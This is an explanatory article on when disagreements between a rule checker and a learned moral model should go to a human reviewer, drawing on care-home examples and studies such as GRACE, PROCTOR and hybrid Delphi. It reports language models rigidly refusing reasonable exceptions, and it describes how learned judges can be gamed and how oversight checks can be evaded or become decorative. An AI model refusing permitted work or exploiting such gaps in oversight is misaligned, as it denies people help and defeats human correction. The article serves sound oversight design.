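# When a disagreement between a rule checker and a learned moral model should go to a human

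## Rule checkers, learned moral models and the decision to ask a human

Some AI systems send messages, book appointments and pay bills on people's behalf. Machine ethics, the field that studies how such systems can act acceptably, has two long-standing ways of constraining them. In the top-down approach, developers write rules and test every proposed action against them. In the bottom-up approach, they train a model on examples of human judgment and use it to score the action. Many recent designs combine the two, so a proposed action goes through two checks before the system carries it out.

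The rule checker and the learned moral model sometimes disagree, so the designer has to decide in advance which verdict takes effect and which disagreements a person should review. Reviewing every disagreement would soon overwhelm the reviewers, but some human review is needed to correct errors.

### The two modules

The *constraint module*, or rule checker, tests a proposed action against explicit rules and returns a verdict such as permit or forbid. It returns the same verdict whenever the facts are the same, and anyone can look up the rule behind it. The *learned moral model* predicts how people would judge the action morally. It is either a model trained for this purpose or a general language model prompted to do it. It outputs an *acceptability score*, m, which estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that careful human review would find the action acceptable.

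A designer wants both a rule checker and a learned model because they work from different information. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, describes a payment desk where rules cover the transfer limits and blocked accounts. The rules can't assess a note claiming that the CEO approved the payment by phone and that nobody should call back. A language model can detect the pressure in that note, but it misses limits. The catalogue also reports a hackathon team's test on 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which nobody should have paid. The model alone paid 178 of the 300, and the coded checks alone paid 89. A combination that paid only when both approved the invoice paid none of them, but it held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone.

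Those figures somewhat overstate how well the combination works. On a set the team ran blind, before adding later checks, the combination still paid 29 of 600 bad invoices, compared with 337 for the model alone and 174 for the checks alone. The model was also small, and Handschuh and colleagues took the numbers from the team's result files without rerunning them. Still, the combination did much better than either the model or the checks alone, which is the basic reason for having both. The setting is payment fraud, where the right answer is far less open to dispute than in most moral questions.

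### Three requests in a care home

A hypothetical example of the moral version is a care home assistant that sends messages to residents and their families and handles routine requests, including payments.

1. **The late message.** A rule forbids messages after 9 pm. A resident comes back safely later that evening, and the assistant proposes to tell his daughter. The learned model gives the message a high score.
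2. **The fee reminder.** A resident's monthly fee is overdue and every rule permits a reminder. His wife died yesterday. The learned model gives the reminder a low score.
3. **The savings transfer.** A resident asks the assistant to move her savings to a relative. Every rule permits it. The learned model gives the transfer a low score, because the conversation resembles cases in which someone was putting an older person under pressure.

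The rule is stricter than the learned model in the late message but more lenient in the fee reminder and the savings transfer. Which of the two is stricter greatly affects what a human reviewer can correct.

### Why rules go wrong

*When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2024) uses the rule "no vehicles in the park" to show how a constraint can forbid both too much and too little. Read literally, the rule keeps out ambulances and wheelchairs, which it plainly should not. It also lets in drones, which are not quite vehicles but can be just as dangerous and disruptive. The late message is wrongly blocked, like the ambulance. The fee reminder and the savings transfer are wrongly allowed, like the drones, because whoever wrote the rules had not thought of bereavement or of a coercive nephew.

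Adding exceptions would only partly fix this, and the main experiment in the same work suggests why. It tested a rule that nearly everybody knows, which is not to cut in line. Awad and colleagues, who described the experiment in a 2022 preprint, recruited 407 people online and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Participants read 25 short scenarios, set in a deli, at a bathroom or at airport security, in which somebody wanted to skip the line. One customer had dropped his soup spoon and needed another, one was diabetic and urgently needed sugar, and one just wanted a sandwich. Participants answered yes or no to whether skipping the line was acceptable. They also rated how much better or worse off it would leave the people waiting and the person cutting in, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

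People accepted cutting in line to varying degrees. If they had simply applied the rule "don't cut", approval would have been low in every scenario. The researchers also considered a patched rule that lets anyone cut who does not want the line's main service (a sandwich at the deli, say). People applying that rule would have sorted the scenarios into clear yeses and noes, but they did not. Of all the ratings, the one about everyone doing the same correlated most strongly with the verdicts.

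People treat some rule-breaking as acceptable, and they seem to decide from the particulars of the case. A checker that enforces its rules to the letter will therefore forbid some things that a careful reviewer would allow. The study is a limited guide to care homes, because breaking the rules of a deli queue doesn't badly hurt anyone, and because the researchers say they measured what people think is right, not what is right.

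In a 2025 summary of the study by Awad and colleagues, the best models predicted participants' yes-or-no answers with only about 79% accuracy, even after training on data from the same experiment. Some of the errors presumably reflect disagreement between people. If reviewers would split on a case, a middling score m may be correct.

### Why learned judgment goes wrong

A model trained on human judgments also learns their flaws. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, point to Delphi, which was trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments and predicted such judgments accurately, but still showed systematic biases. Awad and colleagues argue that a learned model will also tend to err when a case that should count as an exception looks very different from anything in its training data. Designers often rely on the model to handle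 such cases.

Evidence from related settings shows errors in both directions. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) compared how people and language models from four families made the same decisions under a stated policy. The models overwhelmingly refused to make exceptions. People were more flexible, especially when the breach was trivial, such as a price one cent over a limit. They also bent rules when obeying would do real harm. For example, 83.3% would drive through a red light to help someone who had fainted on the pavement ahead. Newer models may be less rigid than these, which date from early 2025. But a learned module built by prompting a language model with the house rules may simply repeat the rule checker's verdict. The late message would then get a low score, and no disagreement would appear.

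*SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark in which models apply written content policies to conversations, found the opposite failure. Where the policies contained exceptions, most models made most of their errors on the exception rules. A common error was applying an exception because one phrase seemed to meet its condition, while missing other context showing that it did not apply. A care-home model with this fault might allow any late message containing the words "safely back". A high score for an action that a rule forbids is therefore a reason to look at the case, but fairly weak evidence that the rule is wrong.

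### GRACE: moral reasoning apart from goal pursuit

Jahn and colleagues answer these problems with an architecture. GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt, wraps an existing agent. Their complaint about ordinary agents is that a single function both pursues the goal and respects the norms, so that nobody can inspect, contest or verify the moral part separately. GRACE splits the work up:

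- The *Moral Module* uses explicit logic to derive which types of action are permissible, from a list of reasons and a priority order among them.
- The *Decision-Making Module* contains the original agent, which picks the concrete action that best serves its goal within the permitted types.
- The *Guard* checks that the concrete action really falls under a permitted type, and blocks it otherwise.
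- A *Moral Advisor* outside the system, such as a human overseer or an expert committee, gives feedback on particular cases.

In their worked example, Jahn and colleagues give a hypothetical therapy assistant two initial reasons: to protect private data and to follow the patient's explicit wishes, with the second taking priority. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private data, so the Moral Module derives a single requirement, to protect it, which rules out calling for help. The Decision-Making Module proposes no action, and the Guard allows this because it discloses no data. The Moral Advisor then objects that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The Moral Module adds this as a third reason and ranks it above privacy.

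Next, the patient sends the same message with a plea not to intervene. The risk of harm now overrides privacy, as intended. But the patient's wish also conflicts with reporting the risk, and no priority is set between the two. The Moral Module therefore returns both options as permissible and leaves the choice to the Decision-Making Module. If that module chooses to call for help, the Guard verifies that the number belongs to an emergency service.

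GRACE makes the moral reasoning legible, and the example shows how a rule base can grow as its failures are corrected. It offers less help in deciding when to ask a human. In the first exchange, the human intervenes after the assistant has failed to act, so the correction benefits only later patients. In the second, a conflict between a suicidal patient's wish and his safety goes to the part of the system that pursues therapeutic goals, and no step requires that part to consult anyone. A footnote suggests that a more advanced version might have the Moral Advisor resolve conflicts between components. GRACE also lacks a learned moral model that gives a second verdict on the same action. It has two proof-of-concept implementations but has not yet been fully evaluated.

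### What happens when nobody asks

What GRACE lacks is a *trigger*, the test that decides whether a case goes to a human. *Escalation* means holding a case and sending it to a human for decision. Every case that the trigger leaves alone gets the *default verdict*, the one that takes effect if nobody asks a human. In the care home the default is the rule checker's verdict. Other choices are possible, and without any escalation they lead to different evenings:

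| Case | Rule checker's verdict is the default | Learned model's verdict is the default | Stricter verdict is the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late message | Daughter hears nothing | Message goes out | Daughter hears nothing |
| Fee reminder | Reminder goes out | No reminder | No reminder |
| Savings transfer | Money moves | Money stays | Money stays |

The middle column looks best only because the learned model happens to be right in all three cases. It will sometimes be wrong, as it would be if the resident had wanted for years to help her nephew buy a house.

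The choice of default verdict determines which mistakes human review can correct. If the rule checker's verdict is the default, reviewers look for the rules' mistakes. A wrong score from the learned model cannot cause a wrong action by itself, but it can waste a reviewer's time on a sound verdict or fail to flag a bad one. If the learned model's verdict is the default, the roles swap, and reviewers look for the model's biases and other mistakes when the rule checker disagrees with it. If the stricter verdict is the default, a wrong action goes ahead only when both checks allow it, so a disagreement can only alert a reviewer to excessive caution.

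Holding a case for a human also has effects. If the late message waits in a queue until a nurse reads it at breakfast, escalating it has the same effect as forbidding it. Delaying a savings transfer by a day, however, usually does very little harm.

A *missed conflict* is a case in which the two modules disagree and careful review would overturn the default verdict, but the trigger does not escalate it. Suppose the trigger does not escalate the savings transfer, and the nephew was indeed applying pressure. The transfer goes through, and the low score is only logged. Handschuh and colleagues use the term *decorative check* for a check that a system computes and records but that nothing depends on.

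A *shared error* is harder to find because both modules give the same wrong verdict, with little margin between them, so no disagreement appears. If the nephew types the request himself from his aunt's account, in her usual friendly tone, the rules permit the transfer and the learned model may well score it high. The 29 bad invoices that passed both checks in the blind hackathon run were shared errors. A trigger that relies on disagreement cannot catch such errors, however sensitive it is.

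A more sensitive trigger misses fewer conflicts but increases *review volume*, the number of cases escalated in a given period. Handschuh and colleagues warn that sending every disagreement at the payment desk to a person would overwhelm the staff.

### Letting the rules win

A designer can avoid much of this by always letting the same side prevail. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, defends such a design after months of running PROCTOR, a system that automatically rewrites prompts for language models that do contract analysis, legal compliance review and code assessment. One language model drafts an edit to a prompt, and fixed checks count the changes, scan for forbidden instructions and confirm that the edited prompt still parses. A second language model, the Teacher, then grades the edit. Wahi's rule is that "a mechanical rejection overrides an LLM approval, never the reverse."

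M is 1 if the edit passes the fixed checks, and T is 1 if the Teacher approves it. Otherwise, each is 0. The system applies the edit only if both are 1 (M ∧ T = 1). The Teacher can block an edit that passed the checks, but its approval cannot override a failed check. The last column of the table shows the results for the care home. The system stops the reminder and the transfer, and the late message stays unsent however high its score.

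The best argument for the design is that a language model's errors can be consistently biased in one direction. Wahi compared a model's ratings of code with those of human experts. One program never released the memory it took, and would crash under sustained load. The model gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and the expert gave it 1. Another program silently discarded every error, which the model praised as defensive. An optimiser can exploit a consistent bias, and so can a person who learns which phrases raise the score. Persuasion doesn't change the result of a fixed check. A fixed check also takes almost no compute, whereas grading an edit takes thousands of tokens (the chunks of text that a language model processes) and re-running the evaluation takes tens of millions.

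The production record gives weaker support for ranking rules over the model than it seems to. Over roughly fifty rounds of editing, PROCTOR logged 13 rejections or reversals. Six were edits that passed the fixed checks and won the Teacher's approval, then made measured performance worse, in one case cutting a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Those were caught by later measurement, and the ranking played no part. Three more contained instructions for the target model to read files or run commands, which fixed checks are good at stopping. Two broke a cap on examples, but the drafting model's instructions allowed three examples per edit and the check allowed one, so these edits may have been good. Because the fixed checks run before the Teacher grades anything, the log cannot show how often a rule stopped an edit that the Teacher would have approved.

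Wahi also concedes the general weakness that fixed checks catch only what somebody thought to list. For a moral system, the more serious objection concerns the effect of a wrong rejection. In PROCTOR, the drafting model gets the reason and tries again. But a wrong rejection in the care home leaves the daughter worrying for a night, and no reviewer ever learns of it, because a rule's rejection is final under this design.

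Handschuh and colleagues give conditions for letting the strictest verdict win, and these fit this objection well. Wrongly choosing the stricter outcome should do much less harm than wrongly choosing the looser one, the sources should work from different information, and the cautious outcome should not be final, so that a hold leads to a person or a later step. They advise against this design when both errors are about equally harmful, or when strictness itself does harm, as with a withheld emergency call. The savings transfer easily meets the conditions if someone reviews the held request. The late message does not, so an assistant that handles both needs a way to refer a rule's rejection to a person.

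## Putting the two verdicts in a form that can be compared

Before the care home assistant can refer a rule's rejection to a person, it has to detect that the learned model disagrees with the rule. A rule checker usually returns one of a few named results, whereas a learned model returns a score, a label or a sentence. Converting both to one scale loses information, including some that a reviewer could have used to identify the kind of problem the case poses.

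### What a rule checker can return

A checker that returns only permit or forbid cannot show when a rule does not apply or could not be evaluated. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft industry standard for software that controls access to data and other resources, allows four results: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate. Each rule has a condition and an effect, either Permit or Deny. The rule returns its effect if the condition is true, NotApplicable if the condition is false, and Indeterminate if the checker cannot evaluate the condition.

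The care home's rule against messages after 9 pm has the effect Deny. For a message at 4 pm, it returns NotApplicable, which does not mean the message is permitted. A designer who lets through everything that no rule forbids can no longer distinguish actions that someone considered and allowed from actions that no one considered.

Missing facts can go unnoticed in a similar way. By default, a rule that looks up a missing fact gets an empty list rather than an error. If the fraud database was down, a rule against transfers from accounts with a fraud flag would find no flag and return NotApplicable. If the rule's author marks the fact as required, the checker returns Indeterminate and can list the missing fact, so the calling software can fetch it and try again.

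The draft has no verdict halfway between Permit and Deny, but a checker can attach advice to either. A home could use that advice as a graded warning, for example by permitting a transfer and noting that it is ten times the resident's usual amount. A trigger that reads only the verdict would miss the warning.

### What a learned model can return

Delphi, a model trained on crowdsourced moral judgments, labels an action positive, negative or discretionary (up to the individual) and adds a short phrase. It describes "throwing a metal ball" as dangerous and "throwing a meat ball" as rude, a difference that is lost if only the negative label is kept. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) merges discretionary with positive in one of its accuracy measures because the boundary between them is often unclear. That is reasonable for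 scoring a model, but a trigger for human review should keep them separate, because a positive label on an action that a rule forbids is a much better reason to question the rule than a discretionary label.

A model can also estimate how human answers divide. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) represents human judgment of a dilemma as the share of people who call the action acceptable. It prompts a model once for each human answer, calculates the share of the model's answers that call the action acceptable, and takes the absolute difference between the two shares. On this measure, an action that 55% of people accept is very different from one that 95% accept, though both would get the same majority label.

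Even a share can hide something important. Suppose ten raters must say whether a fee reminder is acceptable, and five say yes. Perhaps five firmly approve and five firmly object. Or perhaps all ten find both answers reasonable and pick one at random. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, give a model of this. Leaving out careless mistakes, and for a yes-or-no question, it comes to

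P(yes) = a + f · b

where a is the share of raters who accept only "yes", b is the share who find both answers reasonable, and f is the fraction of that second group who choose "yes" when forced. The divided raters give 0.5 + f · 0 and the relaxed ones give 0 + 0.5 · 1, so both come out at 0.5. The divided raters have a real moral dispute that the home needs to settle. With the relaxed ones, either outcome would do and a review would waste somebody's time.

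Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable. In their test, five commercial language models rated online comments for toxicity. The usual validation method, which forces one answer per rater, picked a model that performed 34% worse than the one their method picked.

A middling acceptability score m may also reflect the model's own uncertainty. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared models' probabilities with the proportions of people making each choice. Models that agreed more often with people were not reliably better calibrated, and some models' indecision seemed to come from their own uncertainty rather than from real ambiguity in the dilemma. The best agreement was 0.65, for GPT-4o-Mini, so newer models may well do better.

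Reducing a judgment to a label also discards the reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the human majority's moral label 88% to 89% of the time, about as often as the human annotators agreed with one another. But the models and the annotators differed in the moral grounds they chose for those labels. A rule against late messages exists to let people sleep, so a reviewer would want to know whether the model's high score accounts for sleep.

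The assistant should keep the original outputs alongside any common scale. The *disagreement margin*, D, is the learned model's probability that the rule's verdict is wrong. If m is the model's probability that an action is permissible, D is m when the rule forbids the action and 1 − m when the rule permits it. Computing D takes only the verdict and the score, but the assistant should also store which rule fired, which facts were missing and what reasons the model gave.

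### Which way the disagreement runs

For the late message, a reviewer has to decide whether to release an action that a rule has blocked. For the fee reminder and the savings transfer, the reviewer has to decide whether to stop an action that the rules would allow.

There may also be no rule that covers a request. Suppose a resident's daughter asks the assistant for a daily summary of her father's conversations. No rule mentions such summaries, and the model gives the request a low score. D has no value until the designer decides how to treat requests that no rule covers. If they count as permitted, D is high and the case looks just like the savings transfer. But the reviewer's job is different, because there is no rule to correct and the decision will probably become the home's policy on summaries.

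### How Delphi's hybrid version reconciles verdicts

A hybrid version of Delphi puts rule-based and learned verdicts on the same scale and then reconciles them. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), an earlier examination of Delphi, suggested that averaging over many annotators might leave its principles inconsistent. On odd queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs", Delphi also makes mistakes that people rarely make. Jiang and colleagues therefore added explicit rules in the hybrid version, which they illustrate with the example "shooting a bear to save your child".

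1. **Parse the event.** A parser splits it into "shooting a bear" and "save your child". A language model writes paraphrases, such as "defending your child by shooting a bear", and a filter removes those that change the meaning.
2. **Gather verdicts.** Delphi judges the whole event, the paraphrase and each part. A separate common-sense model infers what surrounds the event, for example that the person wanted to protect somebody and would need a gun. Hand-written rules look for morally important terms in these inferences and return verdicts of their own. The rules implement ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill", "do not cause pain" and "obey the law". Every verdict becomes −1 (negative), 0 (neutral) or 1 (positive).
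3. **Link the verdicts.** The system draws a link between any two verdicts that violate a logical constraint, as when two versions of the same rule give different answers.
4. **Solve for the most consistent set.** An optimiser decides which verdicts to keep, and a majority vote among those gives the final answer.

The optimisation is a maximum satisfiability problem, or MAX-SAT, which means satisfying as many weighted conditions as possible when they cannot all hold. For each verdict i, xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps it and 0 if not, and wᵢ is its weight. For each linked pair, xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the system drops at least one of the two. The system maximises

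Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ.

Delphi's verdicts on the whole event and its paraphrases have weight 3. Its verdicts on the parts have weight 1, as do the rules' verdicts. The verdicts for the bear are as follows.

| Verdict | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi on "shooting a bear to save your child" | Negative | 3 |
| Delphi on "defending your child by shooting a bear" | Neutral | 3 |
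| Delphi on "shooting a bear" | Negative | 1 |
| Delphi on "save your child" | Positive | 1 |
| Killing rule, one version | Negative | 1 |
| Killing rule, another version | Neutral | 1 |
| Rules on pain, on the law and on overall moral tone | Neutral | 1 each |

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the only links run from Delphi's negative verdict on the whole event to the five neutral verdicts. Keeping everything scores 13, the total weight. Dropping the negative verdict loses 3 but satisfies five links, for a score of 15. Dropping the five neutral verdicts instead loses 7 and gains 5, for a score of 11. The system therefore drops Delphi's verdict on the event it was asked about. Five neutral, two negative and one positive verdict remain, so the final answer is neutral, as in the published example.

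Under the formula, the surviving verdicts also need not be fully consistent. Dropping a verdict subtracts its weight from the score and adds one point for each conflict with a verdict that stays. A verdict of weight 3 that conflicts with only two others will survive, and those two may survive as well. A rule also has little power here, since "do not kill" has a weight of 1 and can be outvoted. This is very different from a constraint module whose prohibition stands unless a person overturns it.

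The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on morally charged queries that users typed into the public demo, but 2.0% less accurate on a sample of Delphi's ordinary test cases. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* that the demo received more than four million queries in all.

The hybrid resolves every inconsistency without consulting a person, however close the result. The share of weight it discards could serve as a measure of disagreement. In the simplified bear example the system discards 3 of 13 units of weight, or 23%, while an event on which every verdict agrees would score zero. A designer could send cases above a chosen share to a human. This is an inference from how the system works, and Jiang and colleagues neither propose nor test it. They do note that the graph of verdicts can itself be the output when nobody needs a single answer.

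Such a signal may be unreliable because the researchers chose the weights for accuracy, not to measure disagreement. Several verdicts also come from the same model or principle, so one mistake can count more than once. The signal should also include conflicts among the verdicts that survive. The researchers' test data would allow a first check because it separates events on which all five annotators agreed from those on which they differed. If the discarded share isn't higher when annotators differed, the signal is probably useless.

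### Why the two sides disagree

A large disagreement doesn't reveal its own cause, and the cause determines whether asking a person will help. Jones, Wray and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, classify the conflicts that an autonomous system can meet among its own rules, goals and norms:

- *Unsatisfiability*: the constraints contradict each other directly, or appeal to values with no common measure.
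- *Mutual exclusivity*: the constraints are coherent, but no available action satisfies them all. There may be too little time or space, or satisfying one may make another impossible.
- *Uncertainty*: the system lacks knowledge about the world, or chance affects the outcome.

Designers can often remove contradictions in the rules' wording before deployment, but conflicts that depend on the situation are much harder to anticipate. The classification covers conflicts among constraints, so it fits disagreements between a checker and a model only loosely, and it doesn't cover cases where the model is simply wrong.

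| Cause | Nearest type of conflict | Care home example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts | Uncertainty | The door log and the care record differ on whether a resident is back | Correct the facts and run both checks again |
| Vague rule | Uncertainty | A rule forbids "non-urgent" late messages | A person decides the case, and the home clarifies the rule |
| Missing exception | Mutual exclusivity | The home cannot both keep the evening quiet and reassure a worried daughter | A person decides the case, and the home adds an exception |
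| Model error | None | The phrase "safely back" raises the score of any message | Keep the rule's verdict and correct the model |
| Two defensible answers | Unsatisfiability | A father's privacy competes with his daughter's wish to look after him | A person with authority chooses |

Asking a reviewer for a moral judgment is pointless if the facts are wrong and the reviewer sees the same record as the machine. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested six recent models on tax cases with damaged inputs. When a required fact was missing, the models mostly abstained. When two stated facts contradicted each other, the strongest models gave the answer for the undamaged case without mentioning the contradiction. The same models reported the contradiction when asked to check the input rather than solve the case. Adding one checking call before the solving step recovered much of this ability to detect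 contradictions, with little loss of accuracy. An assistant could make a similar call before comparing verdicts, although it may work less well on a nurse's notes, which are much less tidy than a tax record.

A case can call for adding a missing exception to a policy as well as making a decision. In one simulation by Jones and colleagues, an uncrewed ship has urgent orders to return to base, but a sailor has gone overboard. A policy that weighed fuel against the chance of rescue sometimes sent the ship home after it had already spotted the sailor. Most people would find that appalling, because they treat rescue as a duty once somebody is in sight, though the researchers assumed this expectation and did not survey anyone. A policy of never leaving a sailor the ship had spotted performed nearly as well overall across 1,000 simulated runs. Once the designers have added that exception, nobody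 needs to be asked about it at sea.

In another simulation, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the uncrewed ship can reach only one. Ranking the rules does not help, because the same duty applies to all four. A person could choose which ship to help, but only if the question reaches them in time.

One bad rule can cause many disagreements. *Guarded Commits* (2026) examined a workflow in which people approve machine translations, but some translations could skip review. Reusing earlier approvals removed 16.79% of reviews, with disagreements on 5.35% of all cases. Adding one rule removed another 8.21% of reviews but added disagreements on 5.20% of cases, so about 63% of the reviews it removed would have ended in disagreement. According to the records, the increase came from that rule, which applied more widely than its checks could support. Narrowing the rule would be better than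 sending those cases to people one at a time.

When a case has two defensible answers, no repair will settle the disagreement, because reasonable people would still choose differently. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the learned model can recognise these cases. It studied whether language models can tell which conditions an automatic checker is able to verify. Models gave confident but opposite answers, where real ambiguity should have left several of them unsure, and the same model reversed itself when the wording changed but the meaning didn't. One model's label of "ambiguous" or "clear" is therefore weak evidence of why the checker and the learned model disagree.

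Sorting a sample by hand is slower but sounder. For *AutoVerifier* (2026), a system that checks answers against a reference, the researchers sorted 80 disagreements, 20 from each of four benchmarks, without seeing the system's reasons. They classed each one as a real checking error, an ambiguous reference, a case with several valid answers, or a faulty label. A care home could sort a month's disagreements the same way in an afternoon. It should also allow for some of the human answers being mistakes, since reviewers get tired.

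### Reddit's study of disagreements

The largest attempt to sort disagreements by cause comes from content moderation. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, examined more than 193,000 past decisions on Reddit, where both authors work. A language model acted as auditor. It received the post, the site's and the community's rules, past decisions and a proposed decision to approve or remove. It then had to cite a rule and say whether the rules could also support the opposite decision, before placing the proposal on one of three levels:

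- *Robustly defensible*: a rule directly and clearly authorises the decision.
- *Plausibly defensible*: the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it.
- *Indefensible*: no rule authorises it, or the reasoning relies on something outside the rules.

The *defensibility index* is the share of decisions on the first two levels. The *ambiguity index* is the share of decisions for which the auditor found that the opposite choice was also supportable.

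In a sample of 19,899 decisions chosen to include many contested cases, the moderation model and the human moderators disagreed 6,760 times. The auditor found the model's decision indefensible in 1,311 of these (19.4%) and defensible in the other 5,449 (80.6%). A conventional accuracy score would count all 6,760 as model errors.

A disagreement may need a human even when the model's decision is "defensible", which means only that the written rules could support it. The 80.6% of disagreements in this category include cases in which the rules supported both answers and cases in which the model followed the written rules while the moderator applied an unwritten norm. The study does not report how many there were of each. For example, a fee reminder to a man widowed yesterday is defensible under the care home's rules, but a nurse would still stop it. In a moral system, the cases in which people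 depart from the written rules are often the ones most worth escalating.

The ambiguity index has a similar problem. The auditor found the opposite decision supportable for 86% to 90% of *indefensible* decisions. This is unsurprising, since the opposite of a bad decision is often a good one. Based on the published rates for the sample representing ordinary traffic, roughly three in ten cases counted as ambiguous were indefensible decisions.

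The study's best evidence concerns vague rules. O'Herlihy and Català had the same auditor judge 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large question-and-answer community, against three versions of the same rules. With headings alone, the ambiguity index was 18.2%. Adding short descriptions and examples cut it to 8.8%, and the full text with exceptions cut it to 7.4%. For removals, the index fell from 32.0% to 10.2%, presumably because a removal must be based on a rule, whereas an approval needs only the absence of a violation. So a home that gives its learned model only a list of rule headings may create disagreements that a paragraph of explanation would remove. Few homes will have rules as thorough as r/AskReddit's, which its moderators have refined for more than a decade.

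Output confidence in the study also did not identify the contested cases, staying between 0.95 and 0.99 whether or not the model and the moderators agreed. O'Herlihy and Català attribute this to measuring confidence at the end of the answer, when the model has already committed to a line of reasoning. They built another signal from the probabilities of key words in the auditor's reasoning and verdict. Over repeated runs, this signal varied more in disagreements than in agreements, with an average spread of 0.081 against 0.052. A care home model that reports 0.97 for every message would give a trigger almost no information about which messages to send to a human.

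The researchers simulated a gate that allows automatic decisions only in communities with a defensibility index of at least 90% and an ambiguity index of at most 15%. Among 270 communities with enough data, the gate would have automated 78.6% of decisions and sent the rest to people. The indefensible share of automated decisions would have been 2.72%, about 52% lower than the 5.66% without the gate. The paper reports a risk reduction of 64.9%, which is close to the 62% obtained by also counting every indefensible decision sent to a person as prevented. Lowering the defensibility requirement to 85% changed nothing, so the ambiguity limit determined which decisions were automated.

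All of this used past data, and Reddit had not deployed the system. The levels are also one language model's judgments. They correlated at 0.66 with ratings from 121 people, which is encouraging, but that check covered only 30 cases, a small sample for so many decisions. In one calibration test, the same model served as both moderator and auditor, and a model may be more likely to rate its own decisions as defensible.

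The gate's main weakness for the care home is that it sorts whole communities rather than individual cases. An equivalent gate might automate every action under a clear rule and send every action under a vague one to a nurse. The rule on fee reminders is clear and almost always right, so the widower's reminder would go out without anyone seeing it.

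## Setting a confidence threshold for the learned model

For a learned model's score to trigger a review, the designer must set a confidence threshold below which a person looks at the case. The standard method is to weigh the effort of a review against the harm of a mistake. This makes the threshold easy to derive, but it assumes that a model with a confidence of 0.9 is right nine times in ten. On contested moral questions, the evidence is mostly against that assumption.

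### Chow's rule

Suppose for now that the care home assistant follows the learned model's verdict and not the rule checker's. It carries out an action if the model's acceptability score, m, is at least 0.5 and otherwise holds back. The model's confidence, p, is the larger of m and 1 − m. Suppose also that the reviewer always decides correctly, and let r be the loss from a review and e the loss from a wrong verdict.

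Escalating then costs r. Acting costs nothing if the verdict is right and e if it is wrong, which averages (1 − p) · e. Escalation is cheaper when r < (1 − p) · e, or

p < 1 − r/e.

This is Chow's rule, from 1970. If a review carries a loss of 5 and an error a loss of 50, the threshold is 1 − 5/50 = 0.9. At a confidence of 0.84, following the model's verdict has an expected loss of 8, so a review is better. At 0.96, the expected loss is only 2, which is less than the loss from a review. In terms of m, the assistant acts above 0.9, refuses below 0.1 and asks a person in between. With two possible verdicts, confidence never falls below 0.5, so the assistant never escalates a case under this rule if the loss from a review is more than half the loss from an error.

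The rule requires knowing only whether the probability is above or below the threshold, as Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. The decision is the same whether the true figure is 0.92 or 0.98. Reviewers also make mistakes, and *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold of q − r/e for a reviewer who is right with probability q. If q is 0.95, the home's threshold drops to 0.85.

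Chow's rule weights every error equally, although wrongly moving a resident's savings does far more harm than wrongly withholding a reminder. It also doesn't use the rule checker's output, so if the late message scores 0.95, it goes out even if the checker's rule forbids it.

Raising the threshold reduces errors but sends more requests to a human for review. Suppose the home handles 1,000 requests a month, and the model's confidence is 0.6 on 40 of them, 0.75 on 60, 0.85 on 100, 0.95 on 300 and 0.99 on 500. If those confidence figures are accurate, the outcomes are as follows.

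| Threshold | Reviews | Wrong verdicts nobody reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 0 | 66 | 3,300 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 35 | 2,250 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 0.97 | 500 | 5 | 2,750 |

The unreviewed wrong verdicts include missed conflicts and shared errors, and a higher threshold reduces both. But raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.97 takes 300 more reviews to catch 15 more errors, so the home spends 100 on staff time to prevent each loss of 50.

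### When confidence overstates accuracy

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that when a model's confidence is off by a constant μ, a threshold of τ in Chow's rule works like a threshold of τ − μ, and the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. If the home's model overstates its accuracy by 0.09, a threshold of 0.9 lets through verdicts that are right only 81% of the time. Acting on such a verdict costs 9.5 on average, nearly twice the cost of a review. An underconfident model wastes money by escalating cases it would have got right.

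A bias of 0.09 is realistic. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on general knowledge, logic and reading. The models' confidence averaged 88%, and they were right 79% of the time. But the bias varied widely by task. On a difficult task, guessing a person's age at death to within a year, their confidence was 34.2% and their accuracy was 9.6%. On easy science questions, almost all of them were underconfident. Subtracting nine points from every score would send more easy cases to reviewers and still let many hard ones through.

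Models that reason before answering were much better calibrated when estimating lifespans. Their average confidence was 53.5%, and their actual chance of being right was 54.2%. For ordinary chat models, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%. The newest of these models date from 2025, so current ones may be better still. But all these questions have factual answers, which makes calibration easier to define and learn than for moral judgments.

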